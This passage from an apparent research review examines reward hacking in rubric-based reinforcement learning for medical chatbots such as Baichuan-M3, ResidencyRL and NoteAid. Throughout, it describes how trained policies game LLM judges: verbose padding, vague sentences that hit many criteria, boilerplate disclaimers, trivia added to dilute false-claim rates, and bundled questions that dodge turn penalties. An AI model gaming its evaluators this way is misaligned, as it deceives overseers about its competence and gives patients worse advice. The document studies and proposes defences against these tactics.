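These scores are hard to interpret because M2 trained on a very similar test. Its training rubrics also consist of weighted yes-or-no criteria for the next reply, and a language model judges whether the reply meets them. Training could therefore have raised the scores by improving M2's medical advice or by teaching it what such rubrics usually contain.

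An experiment at Scale AI suggests that the second effect can be large. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. Three stronger models from different companies scored its replies, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. The untrained model scored 0.25. It scored 0.75 when its prompt included the criteria, with no new medical training, so its low score came mainly from failing to anticipate the criteria.

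Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on a different set of medical rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. But when the same three judges compared replies without seeing the criteria, their average rating for overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7. The replies were also two-thirds longer. A higher HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of better advice when the model has trained on similar rubrics.

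### How a policy exploits a rubric

A policy can exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. To study the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they measured how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three reference models.

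On medical questions, the share of new credits that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3 after 200 steps and fell to 27.7 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score rose to 31.6. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much as the small one.

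Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the undeserved credits, the reply satisfied only part of a criterion, as when a rubric requires questions about both sudden onset and a stiff neck but the reply asks about only one. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied. In the other 29%, the reply was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A policy can earn many of these credits with vague sentences that touch on every likely criterion.

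A stronger judge can't fix gaps in the rubric. The next table shows how the three reference models rated replies from before and after training with the stronger judge, when they weren't shown the rubric's criteria.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Medical questions, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
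| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's replies 85.8% of the time, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's replies 78.4% of the time. After training, the replies had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

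The weights help explain this. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics was for including something in the reply, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list what a reply should mention than every way it could mislead. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 23%, and the decline in quality there was smaller.

After training, the model met 60% of the criteria that asked for a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, but its safety rating fell slightly. A response can meet such a criterion without being much use to the patient. Telling everyone to consult a doctor earns the points, but it doesn't help the woman with the headache decide whether she needs to see one tonight.

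The policy also made more false claims, mainly because it made more claims overall. As its answers to a given question met more of the criteria that reward adding content, they tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong barely changed. The additional false claims still matter because a patient may act on any one of them.

The judges without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate reply to a long one with several errors, which partly explains why they judged long replies harshly. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once and used no human raters for the comparison. The results are good evidence that judging with and without a rubric can lead to different verdicts, but weaker evidence about which replies would be better for patients.

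### Baichuan-M3's four stages

The Baichuan team had seen similar behavior in M2. Dou and colleagues report that rubric training produced verbosity, defensive templates and invented details, because the policy kept adding rarer clinical facts to gain the last few points. They blame criteria that were fixed for each question.

M3's training divides the consultation into taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis, with a separate reward for each stage. The policy's work in one stage becomes the input to the next only if it passes a quality check, which keeps a bad interview from spoiling the training on diagnosis. However, the policy also gets little practice in recognizing at the diagnosis stage that it forgot to ask something, which real doctors often have to do.

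In the history stage, training with ordinary GRPO and one rubric score for the whole interview made the policy cover more of the checklist but ask more redundant questions. Murphy and Saenz saw the opposite because their reward penalized each question, while this one rewarded coverage. A penalty for repetition across the whole conversation reduced the redundancy but made the questions much less logical.

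M3 addresses this by penalizing individual steps. For each flawed exchange, it multiplies the conversation's reward by a factor, such as 0.1 for a repeated question or 0.9 for stiff wording, and compares the result with the group's unpenalized average. In the earlier GRPO example, episode A scored 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Its normal questions keep their advantage of +1.26, but a repeated question's reward falls to 0.08, which gives it an advantage of −1.01. Training therefore discourages that question while reinforcing the rest of the interview. In the team's comparison, scored by GPT-5, this method produced much less repetition with no loss of logic.

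M3 also uses passive simulated patients that mostly answer questions, because M2's more talkative patients had made simulations unstable. In a quarter of the training conversations, the policy starts from a ready-made exchange in which the patient has interrupted with a question, often an anxious one about how serious her illness is. The system hides this exchange from the simulated patient, which might otherwise copy its style and stop being passive. Because the simulated patient has no record of the question, the policy can't learn from the patient's reaction whether its answer was reassuring.

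The team trained separate models for history-taking, health advice and general skills, then combined them into M3. To evaluate M3, they built ScanBench, a set of 303 cases with about 29 checklist items each. M3 scored 74.9 for history-taking, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 above experienced hospital physicians. On questions about danger signs, it scored 75.8, compared with 40.1 for the physicians.

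ScanBench measures how much of a checklist the questions cover, so that last gap doesn't necessarily mean that M3 misses fewer emergencies. M3 had trained on checklists, and the physicians presumably ask what they think they need. Lai and colleagues' tests with GPT-5 showed that a model can cover less of a case and still diagnose it more accurately. M3 also came first for final diagnosis, with 74.4, which is better evidence that its longer interviews are useful.

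### Checking the facts as well as the rubric

M3 has a second source of reward, a fact verifier. A small model splits each reply into separate claims. A search agent then checks each claim against authoritative medical sources and labels it supported, refuted or uncertain. The small model finds about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, so some false claims go unchecked.

To save time, the verifier reuses earlier verdicts on claims with similar meanings. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can therefore treat claims with different dosages as equivalent. They rely on a later step to correct such errors, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it may not separate a safe dose from a dangerous one.

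A model can also game a penalty on the proportion of false claims by adding true but useless ones. Adding 10 of these to a reply with 2 false claims in 10 halves its error rate. M3 tries to prevent this by merging paraphrases and giving central claims more weight. However, it measures how central a claim is by its similarity to the closest sentence in the reply. A trivial fact with a sentence to itself would seem to score highly, so padding with varied trivia might still work.

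A strict penalty can also make the policy say as little as possible. M3 therefore phases the penalty in according to the rubric score:

R = rubric score + λ · fact score

The fact score runs from 0, when every claim is supported, to −1, when none is. The factor λ is meant to teach the model competence first and accuracy second. It is close to 0 for rubric scores below 0.75, reaches 0.5 at 0.85 and is close to 1 above 0.95. Reply B, with its rubric score of 0.20, would lose almost no reward for false claims.

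Phasing in the penalty can reduce the policy's reward for meeting more criteria. If unsupported claims make up a fifth of the weight in a reply, a rubric score of 0.80 gives a total reward of about 0.78, while a rubric score of 0.90 gives only 0.72. This reversal disappears when unsupported claims make up less than 8% of the weight. M3's average is below that threshold, but individual replies may exceed it.

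The results, from February 2026, are encouraging.

| Model | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without the fact reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The fact reward nearly halved the refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by only 1.1 points. The version with more false claims scored higher, which is another reason not to treat HealthBench as a measure of accuracy. The team also tried a fixed penalty, which reduced false claims about as much but lowered the HealthBench score far more.

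The team says M3 has the lowest hallucination rate, 3.5%, in a measure that counts uncertain claims as half an error. GPT-5.2's rate is about 3.8%, and it had slightly fewer refuted claims, so the two are close. The test could favour M3 because it uses a more careful version of the verifier that M3 trained against. At a refuted-claim rate of 2.45%, a reply with 40 claims still contains about one that the evidence refutes.

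M3's HealthBench scores should be read with similar care. M3 has 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as M2, so the new training methods may explain only part of the improvement. The team calls M3's 44.4 on HealthBench Hard a state-of-the-art result and compares it with 42.0 for GPT-5.2, but the team's M2 paper listed the older GPT-5 at 46.2, higher than M3's score. All these scores come from the developer, and newer models have appeared since.

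### Better rubrics and earlier stopping

M3 also updates its rubrics during training. A program searches high-scoring replies for hidden faults and drafts criteria that penalize them, which human experts then approve. These criteria address the shortage of negative criteria. Each one takes effect only if the policy often violates it, and the system retires it once the violations stop. The fault might return after that. The team reports no experiment that isolates the effect of these updates.

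Developers can also stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write replies with the criteria in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those replies when the criteria are removed. When that probability stops rising, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric is meant to teach. In tests with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, stopping at this point lost at most 0.13% of the best reference score, while relying on the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The method detects exploitation of the judge but not omissions from the rubric, because it uses replies that follow the rubric as its standard.

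In real training, several biases in a judge can act at once, which makes it hard to tell when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to observe when the policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one and looks for a widening gap between their scores, because a constant gap could just mean that one judge tends to give higher scores.

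*Rubric Dropout* addresses this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. But on the headache rubric, a reply with no warning can score 1 whenever the ambulance criterion is left out. Random omission also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the policy's errors, and rewards replies for supporting their claims as well as for coverage.

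*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the weakness in the headache example, where easy criteria make up for a missing critical one. One alternative it describes is to group criteria so that a reply earns the points only if it meets all of them. If the ambulance warning and the question about onset formed one 18-point item, the reply without the warning would drop from 0.67 to 0.40. But grouping also removes the partial credit for asking the right question, so if none of the policy's early replies includes both, GRPO has no success on that item to reinforce.

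## Training on whole consultations: ResidencyRL

Baichuan-M2's reward covers a single reply, and M3's covers one stage of a consultation. In ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues give the policy a single score for the whole consultation after it ends. The score covers interviewing the patient, deciding how urgently she needs care, naming a diagnosis, planning her treatment and writing a clinical note.

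An episode can last up to 60 turns of conversation, whereas DoctorAgent-RL and Doctor-R1 stopped at about ten. The policy also gets eight tool calls, which are structured commands for opening the patient's chart, submitting documents and ending the consultation. The policy starts as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. Gemini 3.5 Flash also plays the patient, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the cases, checks them and marks the consultations.

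### Making 57,000 patients

A program first draws each patient's age, ethnicity and location from US statistics. It adds five personality traits and a score for how much effort the patient puts into replies, then picks one of 81 reasons for seeking care. Each reason is equally likely, so nail fungus comes up as often as shortness of breath. The list includes headache but not chest pain, although some of the adversarial cases described below are heart attacks.

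Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the case, including the correct diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. It takes the symptoms from DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis, so that they fit the disease. Complexity ranges from textbook cases at level 1 to cases at level 5 where a rare disease looks like something harmless and the patient gives an unreliable history.

Another model call accepts, corrects or rejects each case, and a program deletes near-duplicates. Liévin and colleagues call the checking model independent, but it is also Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can catch a diagnosis that is impossible at the patient's age. But if Gemini is wrong about how a disease presents, the error could get into the case, pass the check and later count as the right answer.

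The process produced 49,870 routine telehealth cases, 5,000 history-taking cases and 2,583 adversarial ones. Training used them in different proportions, with 83% of episodes routine, 15% history-taking and 2% adversarial.

Each history-taking case contains one hidden, decisive fact. Such a fact can be a detail of the patient's daily life, the exact name of a drug, a feature of a symptom or an exposure such as foreign travel. In one example from the paper, a headache looks like a severe migraine until the patient says that it began like a thunderclap, which points to a bleed.

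### The name of the pill

The paper's main example is Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator with swollen lips who thinks she is having an allergic reaction. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling called angioedema. The simulator's instructions make her polite and very terse. When asked about her medication, she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill." She names the drug if the doctor asks for its exact name or class, but not in response to a general question such as "any other medical history?"

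The policy first checks that she can breathe and swallow. It then asks when the swelling started and whether she takes anything for her blood pressure. When she mentions the pill, it asks for the exact name and how long she has been taking it, and she tells it. After a few more questions, the policy makes these submissions:

| Submission | Content |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Emergency care |
| Diagnosis | Angioedema caused by lisinopril |
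| Possible diagnoses | Eight causes of swelling, ranked by likelihood |
| Management plan | Stop lisinopril, monitor her airway in an emergency department, switch to another type of drug |
| Clinical note | Her symptoms, the new drug, the assessment and the plan |

This is good diagnostic work, and an outcome reward would score it highly. The conversation is less reassuring, because the policy has the drug's name by its ninth message but sends six more sets of questions before classifying Wendi as an emergency. The questions cover ibuprofen, allergies, pregnancy, smoking and dental work, among other things. Some are useful, since ibuprofen can also cause swelling, but Wendi's lips are still getting worse while the policy asks them.

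In its last message, the model tells her that it can't give a final diagnosis and that a provider will be with her shortly. It doesn't tell her to stop taking lisinopril or to go to hospital, because those instructions are in the documents for the clinician. This suits an intake assistant with a doctor waiting to take over. The reward reinforces it by deducting 2 points if the model reveals the clinician's plan to the patient. But someone using a chatbot like this alone at home wouldn't get the advice they most needed.

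### Patients who resist

All the simulated patients answer only the first question in a message, raise one worry at a time and keep their replies under about 50 words. Before replying, the simulator checks its draft for eleven faults, such as knowing too much or being too cooperative. It can't see the policy's reasoning or submissions, or the scoring rubric, so it can't help the policy by confirming a suspected diagnosis.

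Adversarial patients get extra instructions based on nine kinds of danger, including disguised emergencies, unsafe prescriptions, abuse, mental-health crises and attempts to manipulate the doctor. A patient with a disguised emergency plays down her symptoms, blames them on something harmless and resists going to hospital.

Simulated patients have three levels of difficulty. At level 1, the headache patient would admit that the pain came on within seconds as soon as the policy asked. At level 3, she would deflect even that question for several turns, perhaps by saying that she always gets headaches when she's tired, until the policy had probed persistently and kindly. Level 2 is between these two. Her instructions stay the same throughout the episode.

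Adversarial patients appear in only one episode in 50, so the policy probably doesn't learn to distrust everyone who denies a symptom. But it also gets little practice with the patients who are hardest to help.

### A reward with 26 scores

The reward is

R = quality score − penalties

and the quality score is

3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 intake + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style)

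Each of the six parts runs from 0 to 1, so the quality score runs from 0 to 3. The parts combine 26 scores, nearly all on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Part | Most it can add | What the judge looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.67 | Accuracy and ranking of the possible diagnoses |
| Management | 1.00 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety and overall quality |
| Intake | 0.33 | Daily life, medication and past illness, symptoms, exposures |
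| Communication | 0.33 | Rapport, gathering information, responding to emotions |
| Documentation | 0.33 | Nine qualities of a good clinical note |
| Style | 0.33 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the consultation in eight separate calls, each limited to one topic and the documents relevant to it. The separation is meant to stop a warm manner from raising the score for drug doses.

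The safety of the management plan can add at most 0.20, less than good documentation can. If this were the only part of the formula, a policy could make up for a dangerous plan by writing better notes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the same weakness in ordinary rubric rewards by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points on average, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more item without analysing it added 7.3 points.

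Liévin and colleagues therefore subtract large penalties for dangerous mistakes.

| Mistake | Penalty | Cases where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated or harmful treatment | 3.0 | All |
| Invented clinical information | 2.0 | All |
| Revealing the clinician's plan to the patient | 2.0 | All |
| Any other safety problem | 1.0 | All |
| Missed red flag | 3.0 | Adversarial |
| Urgency set too low (under-triage) | 3.0 | Adversarial |
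| Action the case specifically forbids | 3.0 | Adversarial |
| Missed critical question | 2.0 | Adversarial |

Suppose an adversarial consultation earns 2.7 for quality, 90% of the maximum, but misses a red flag. Its reward is 2.7 − 3.0 = −0.3. A clumsy consultation that earns 1.2 for quality but catches the red flag scores much higher. Since quality can't exceed 3, a consultation with a 3-point penalty can't score above zero, however courteous or well documented it is. A consultation with a 2-point penalty can. If the first consultation had caught the red flag but skipped a required question about suicide risk, it would have scored 0.7.

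The total penalty can't exceed 3 points either. Missing a red flag already brings the maximum penalty, so if the policy then also recommends a forbidden drug, the reward is still −0.3. Liévin and colleagues say they add the penalties together to punish compound violations, but because of the cap, two of the worst mistakes get no larger a penalty than one.

A penalty's effect also depends on the other attempts at the same case. Suppose four attempts all miss the red flag and score −0.2, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.6. All four lost the same 3 points, so the penalty cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In standard GRPO, the best of the four gets an advantage of +1.26, the same as episode A earned earlier for recognizing the bleed. Training then reinforces the best-written of the four consultations, even though it missed the red flag. The penalty discourages the mistake only when at least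 one attempt avoids it.

Large penalties also favor caution. Sending a healthy patient to an emergency department mainly lowers the scores for urgency and overall quality, which are worth at most 0.5 together, while sending home an adversarial patient who has an emergency incurs a penalty of 3.0. That balance may be right for one frightening case, but a policy that applied it widely would send many people to emergency departments unnecessarily.

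### Thirty free turns

Formatting errors and failing to end the consultation properly each reduce the reward by 0.5. A length penalty starts at 0.1 for a conversation of 30 turns and rises linearly to 1.0 at 40. Liévin and colleagues found that without this penalty, the policy ran through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of following up a suspicion.

By step 100 of training, the median conversation had grown from about 18 turns to 23. The usual range had widened from 13–24 turns to 16–32, so some conversations went past the limit despite the penalty. The first 29 turns here carry no penalty, whereas every question in Murphy and Saenz's clinics reduced the reward by 0.03. Thorough questioning also earns up to 0.33 for intake, so the longer conversations don't show that the policy had learned when to stop.

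The penalty is based on the number of turns, not questions, so a policy can avoid it by asking several questions at once. Oncologists who reviewed 100 of the trained model's conversations complained that it repeatedly did this. They thought the questions were relevant but warned that grouping them could overwhelm patients, especially those facing a possible cancer diagnosis, and lead to less complete answers.

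In Wendi's conversation, the policy asks in one message whether she has any allergies and whether anyone in her family has had unexplained swelling. She answers only the question about allergies, as the simulator's rules require. The policy never asks about her family again, although its list of possible diagnoses includes hereditary angioedema. The length penalty may have encouraged the policy to ask several questions at once, but the untrained model does this too, so training may just have failed to remove the habit.

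### Results from the judge that trained it

Liévin and colleagues first compared the trained model with the original Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 new routine cases and 200 new adversarial ones. They used the same judge and rubric as in training. The table shows the safety failures in the adversarial cases.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
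| Missed red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triage | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The paper calls the fall in the first two rows "rigorous mitigation of premature closure," which overstates the result, because the model still misses red flags in 63 of 200 patients. The fall in contraindicated actions could be due to chance. Under-triage went from eight patients to nine, but there was little room for improvement.

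The trained model set the urgency too low for only nine patients, so at least 54 of the 63 with a missed red flag still received an urgency rating that met the case's minimum. Some of the missed red flags must therefore have been failures to ask about or mention a danger, not failures to send the patient to the right place. This is better for patients than the rate of missed red flags suggests, but it also means that the improvement in red flags may have prevented few wrong decisions about where to send patients.

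The penalty for missing a red flag applied in only 2% of training episodes, so much of the improvement may have come from asking more questions in general. In routine cases, the model improved most in parts of the history it had neglected before training. The score for asking about social and lifestyle factors rose from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5, and the score for exposures from 2.27 to 3.39. Diagnosis improved less. The share of cases with a good list of possible diagnoses rose from 86.4% to 88.4% in routine cases and from 81.0% to 88.0% in adversarial ones.

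These results are the weakest evidence in the paper, because a policy that had only learned to score well with the judge would also produce them. Liévin and colleagues say the results mainly confirm that the model learned to optimize its training signals.

The researchers also checked whether examples could replace reinforcement learning. They put five of the best consultations from training into the original model's prompt and tested that model on the routine cases.

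| Version | Management (0 to 1) | Thoroughness of the history (0 to 1) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.825 | 0.401 | 16.8 |
| With five examples | 0.843 | 0.521 | 22.3 |
| Trained model | 0.927 | 0.622 | 19.9 |

The examples made the original model ask more questions, but it was still not nearly as good as the trained one. When the five examples were its own best consultations from before training, it did worse than with none. So the trained model had learned more than five transcripts can convey. But Liévin and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on thousands of such transcripts through SFT, or with one trained on fragments like M2. Their claim that turn-by-turn supervision can't teach these skills is therefore untested.

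### What blinded clinicians preferred

The best evidence comes from physicians who read pairs of consultations without knowing which model had conducted them. Clinicians designed the cases, and both models ran inside software that Google had optimized for the original model. The physicians compared 100 pairs, and Liévin and colleagues excluded three because the simulated patient behaved inconsistently.

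In the remaining 97 cases, the physicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% and the original in 10.3%, with the rest tied. They preferred the trained model in 90.7% of cases for completeness of information gathering, 75.3% for the management plan and 66.0% for diagnosis. For the safety of the plan, they preferred the trained model in 42.3% of cases and the original in 3.1%, and the other 54.6% were ties. The trained model was therefore "preferred or tied", as the paper puts it, in 96.9% of cases, compared with 57.7% for the original. The two models did not differ significantly in accuracy, meaning the absence of invented facts.

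The physicians' preference is large, and the model was not trained on their opinions. However, someone reading a transcript can easily see that one doctor asked more questions, but can't see the consequences of asking them. Completeness had the highest win rate and may have influenced the overall verdicts.

In one case, a 64-year-old man had twice lost the ability to speak properly that morning, which suggested a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage that often precedes a stroke. The original model ended the consultation after five exchanges and recorded high blood pressure and diabetes in its note, although he hadn't mentioned either. With the trained model, the consultation took about ten turns. He reported both conditions and his father's death from a stroke, and the model sent him to an emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred the trained model's history and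 plan but asked whether it's better to collect more history or send the patient immediately in an emergency like this.

Liévin and colleagues call the first note a fabrication. It recorded two conditions that nobody had asked the man about. According to the case summary, he did have both, so the original model may have guessed the most common risk factors for a stroke or learned of them from somewhere other than the conversation.

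The physicians also judged 99 of 100 patient interactions realistic. Liévin and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation is good enough to develop skills that transfer. But the physicians only read transcripts, which can seem natural even if a real patient would have misunderstood a question, lost patience by the fifteenth or left the chat. A plausible answer can also be wrong for that patient. When the policy asks about smoking, alcohol and drugs, Wendi replies "No, nothing else", although her record says that she drinks at weekends. A physician who hadn't seen the record would have no reason to object.

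### A judge that leans towards its pupil

Liévin and colleagues used the same 97 cases to check an automated judge against the physicians. The judge scored each consultation on criteria written for that case, and the researchers calculated how much higher the trained model scored than the original.

| Physicians' verdict | Cases | Trained model's median lead with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the trained model | 85 | +0.61 |
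| Preferred the original, or a tie | 12 | +0.31 |

The judge gave the trained model a larger lead in the cases where physicians preferred it, so its scores reflect something physicians care about. But it also gave the model a lead of 0.31 points out of 5 in the cases where physicians didn't prefer it, when an unbiased judge should have given a lead of about zero or less. If all of the 0.31 is bias, it equals half of the model's usual lead in the cases where physicians preferred it. This is a rough estimate from 12 cases, and the judge's detailed criteria don't measure quite the same thing as an overall preference. Liévin and colleagues attribute the bias to training, since the model had been optimized against similar automated scores.

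Another possible cause is that all the models belong to one family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges from Google's Gemma family tended to overrate other Gemma models on HealthBench. The effect is hard to predict, because Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. Judges showed comparatively little bias on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether a reply followed instructions.

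Family preference can't explain ResidencyRL's results by itself, because the original model is also a Gemini. A judge that favoured all Gemini models equally would raise both scores without changing the difference between them. Training could still widen the difference by moving the policy towards the responses that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest. Comparing two Gemini models can't reveal this effect, but a judge from another company would help to detect it.

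Some of the judge's scores are also too close to the maximum to be useful. On the 299 cases from which the physicians' sample came, the original model already averaged 4.98 out of 5 for diagnosis, and the trained model averaged 5.00. The safety score rose from 4.73 to 4.80. At this level, the judge can't distinguish a good consultation from an excellent one, and it may overlook faults that a physician would notice. The documentation score, which makes up a ninth of the quality score, levelled off almost immediately in training, so the model soon had little more to learn from it.

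### Does transfer rule out reward hacking?

Liévin and colleagues argue that the model's consistent gains on unfamiliar tests are evidence against "pure reward hacking," in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the task. This is reasonable in principle, because a trick that raises one judge's scores should be less useful on a test with different patients and scoring, but the strength of the evidence depends on how different the tests are.

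The model improved significantly on AMIE Mx, a set of 120 cases with three visits each, named after AMIE, Google's earlier research system for clinical conversations. Its score rose from 80.1% to 88.4% for management reasoning and from 83.7% to 92.2% for communication, but the gain in diagnosis and management was not significant. On 300 cases in oncology, a specialty absent from its training, it beat the original model overall in 42.9% of cases and lost in 18.6%, with no significant difference in safety and triage. The cases and criteria in both tests were new, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded them, had also supplied the training reward.

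AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are more independent. Both come from outside the project, use different simulated patients and measure whether the diagnosis is right.

| Test | Original | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 81.4% | 85.6% | +4.2 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 53.5% | 60.0% | +6.5 |
| CRAFT-MD, interviews the patient, writes a diagnosis | 58.1% | 62.8% | +4.7 |
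| CRAFT-MD, reads the full case, writes a diagnosis | 81.3% | 84.5% | +3.2 |
| CRAFT-MD, interviews the patient, multiple choice | 82.4% | 84.0% | +1.6 |
| CRAFT-MD, reads the full case, multiple choice | 94.2% | 93.7% | −0.5 |

Liévin and colleagues report that none of these gains was statistically significant. For AgentClinic, the p-values were 0.176 and 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence for the 4.7-point gain on CRAFT-MD, which has 1,273 cases, may be stronger than they suggest. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.01, which would be borderline after correcting for the number of comparisons.

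According to the ResidencyRL paper, the largest gains come where the model has to gather information. The CRAFT-MD results support this only weakly. When the model wrote its own diagnosis, it gained 4.7 points with an interview and 3.2 without one, so most of the improvement appeared without an interview. Training may have made the model better at working out or writing a diagnosis, with interviewing responsible for only a small part of the gain. The trained model did conduct longer interviews on AgentClinic's hospital cases, averaging 15.8 turns instead of 11.2.

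A gain on an outside benchmark doesn't rule out serious reward hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench, which wasn't part of its training. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether a reply gets the decision right for the user. When told only "My baby has a fever," the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

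In that experiment, a judge from the same family as the training judge also detected the decline but made it look smaller. This is a reason to discount the AMIE Mx and oncology results, in which Gemini was again the judge. But the comparison also favors ResidencyRL. When judges compared the Qwen model's replies without a rubric, they preferred the untrained version, as Mahmoud and colleagues also found, whereas the physicians who compared ResidencyRL's consultations preferred the trained version by a wide margin.

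Pure reward hacking is therefore unlikely, mainly because of the physicians' assessments and much less because of the transfer tests. Partial hacking is probable, since the judge gave the trained model higher scores even where the physicians saw no improvement.

Longer training could change the balance. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their training was short and that they don't know how far this kind of reward can be pushed. *Rubric Dropout* checks every 20 training steps whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's is widening. A similar check would help for ResidencyRL, with a model from outside the Gemini family marking consultations from several points in training. The physicians compared only the original model with the trained one, so they couldn't have seen whether the consultations were even better halfway through.

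## Rewarding what the patient understands and feels

Wendi's consultation ended with the right diagnosis in a document she never saw, so she probably couldn't have said what was wrong or what to do about it. Some developers therefore base the reward on the simulated patient's own state. NoteAid-Chatbot is rewarded when the simulated patient passes a test on what the chatbot explained, and RLVER is rewarded when the simulated patient feels better. In both cases a language model plays the patient, and it may follow an explanation that would confuse a real patient, or report feeling better for a bad reason.

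### A test after the conversation

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes NoteAid-Chatbot, which was built to explain discharge notes, which summarize a hospital stay and what the patient should do next. The researchers started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, partly because a model that small might run on a phone.

GPT-4o-mini generated nearly all the training material, including 10,000 synthetic discharge notes, multiple-choice questions about each note, and conversations in which an educator explains the note to a patient. The first training stage used SFT on the conversations for 8,000 notes to teach the model to act as the educator.

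The second stage is reinforcement learning on the remaining notes. The policy has the note in its prompt and talks for up to 20 turns with a patient, also played by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient then answers 5 to 10 questions, each with three options, and the reward is the share it gets right:

R = correct answers / number of questions

Eight correct answers out of ten give a reward of 0.8, and random guessing gives 0.33 on average. Every question has the same weight, so teaching the patient the name of a scan raises the reward as much as teaching her which symptoms mean she should come back.

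The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a second model's estimate of the reward the policy would normally get, whereas GRPO compares several conversations about the same case.

During this stage the chatbot's average message shrank from 169 tokens to 31. Its language also became easier to read, though most of that improvement had come earlier, during SFT. The original model wrote at a US grade level of 10.8, the model after SFT at 7.6 and the final model at 7.2.

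Jang and colleagues also report better coverage of medical topics, based on a rise in the content score from 0.195 to 0.291, but shorter messages can account for the whole rise. The score divides the number of topics in a message by the logarithm of the message's length, so cutting messages from 169 tokens to 31 would by itself multiply it by about 1.49, the same factor by which the score rose. The chatbot was therefore mentioning about as many topics per message as before, and the score doesn't measure how much it said about each one.

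One of their examples shows what the shorter messages leave out. A patient with a double lung transplant asks when to return to hospital. The model trained only with SFT lists more than ten warning signs, including chest pain, severe bleeding and worsening shortness of breath. The final model mentions only a temperature of 101 °F and signs of infection. When the patient asks about medication, the SFT-only model lists 11 drugs. The final model names four and omits CellCept and Prograf, which help stop the body from rejecting the new lungs.

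Jang and colleagues describe the short answers as equivalent in content and recommend giving more detail over several turns. This is reasonable for someone who can't absorb 11 drug names at once, but it works only if the chatbot returns to the missing items or the patient knows to ask about them.

### Thirteen students

Jang and colleagues also tested the chatbot with people. Thirteen university students played patients, each with a real discharge note that only their educator could see. They chatted with the educator for 15 minutes and then took a test of 8 to 10 questions. The five who learned from another student scored 65.0% on average, the four who learned from the chatbot 71.9%, and the four who learned from an expert 75.0%.

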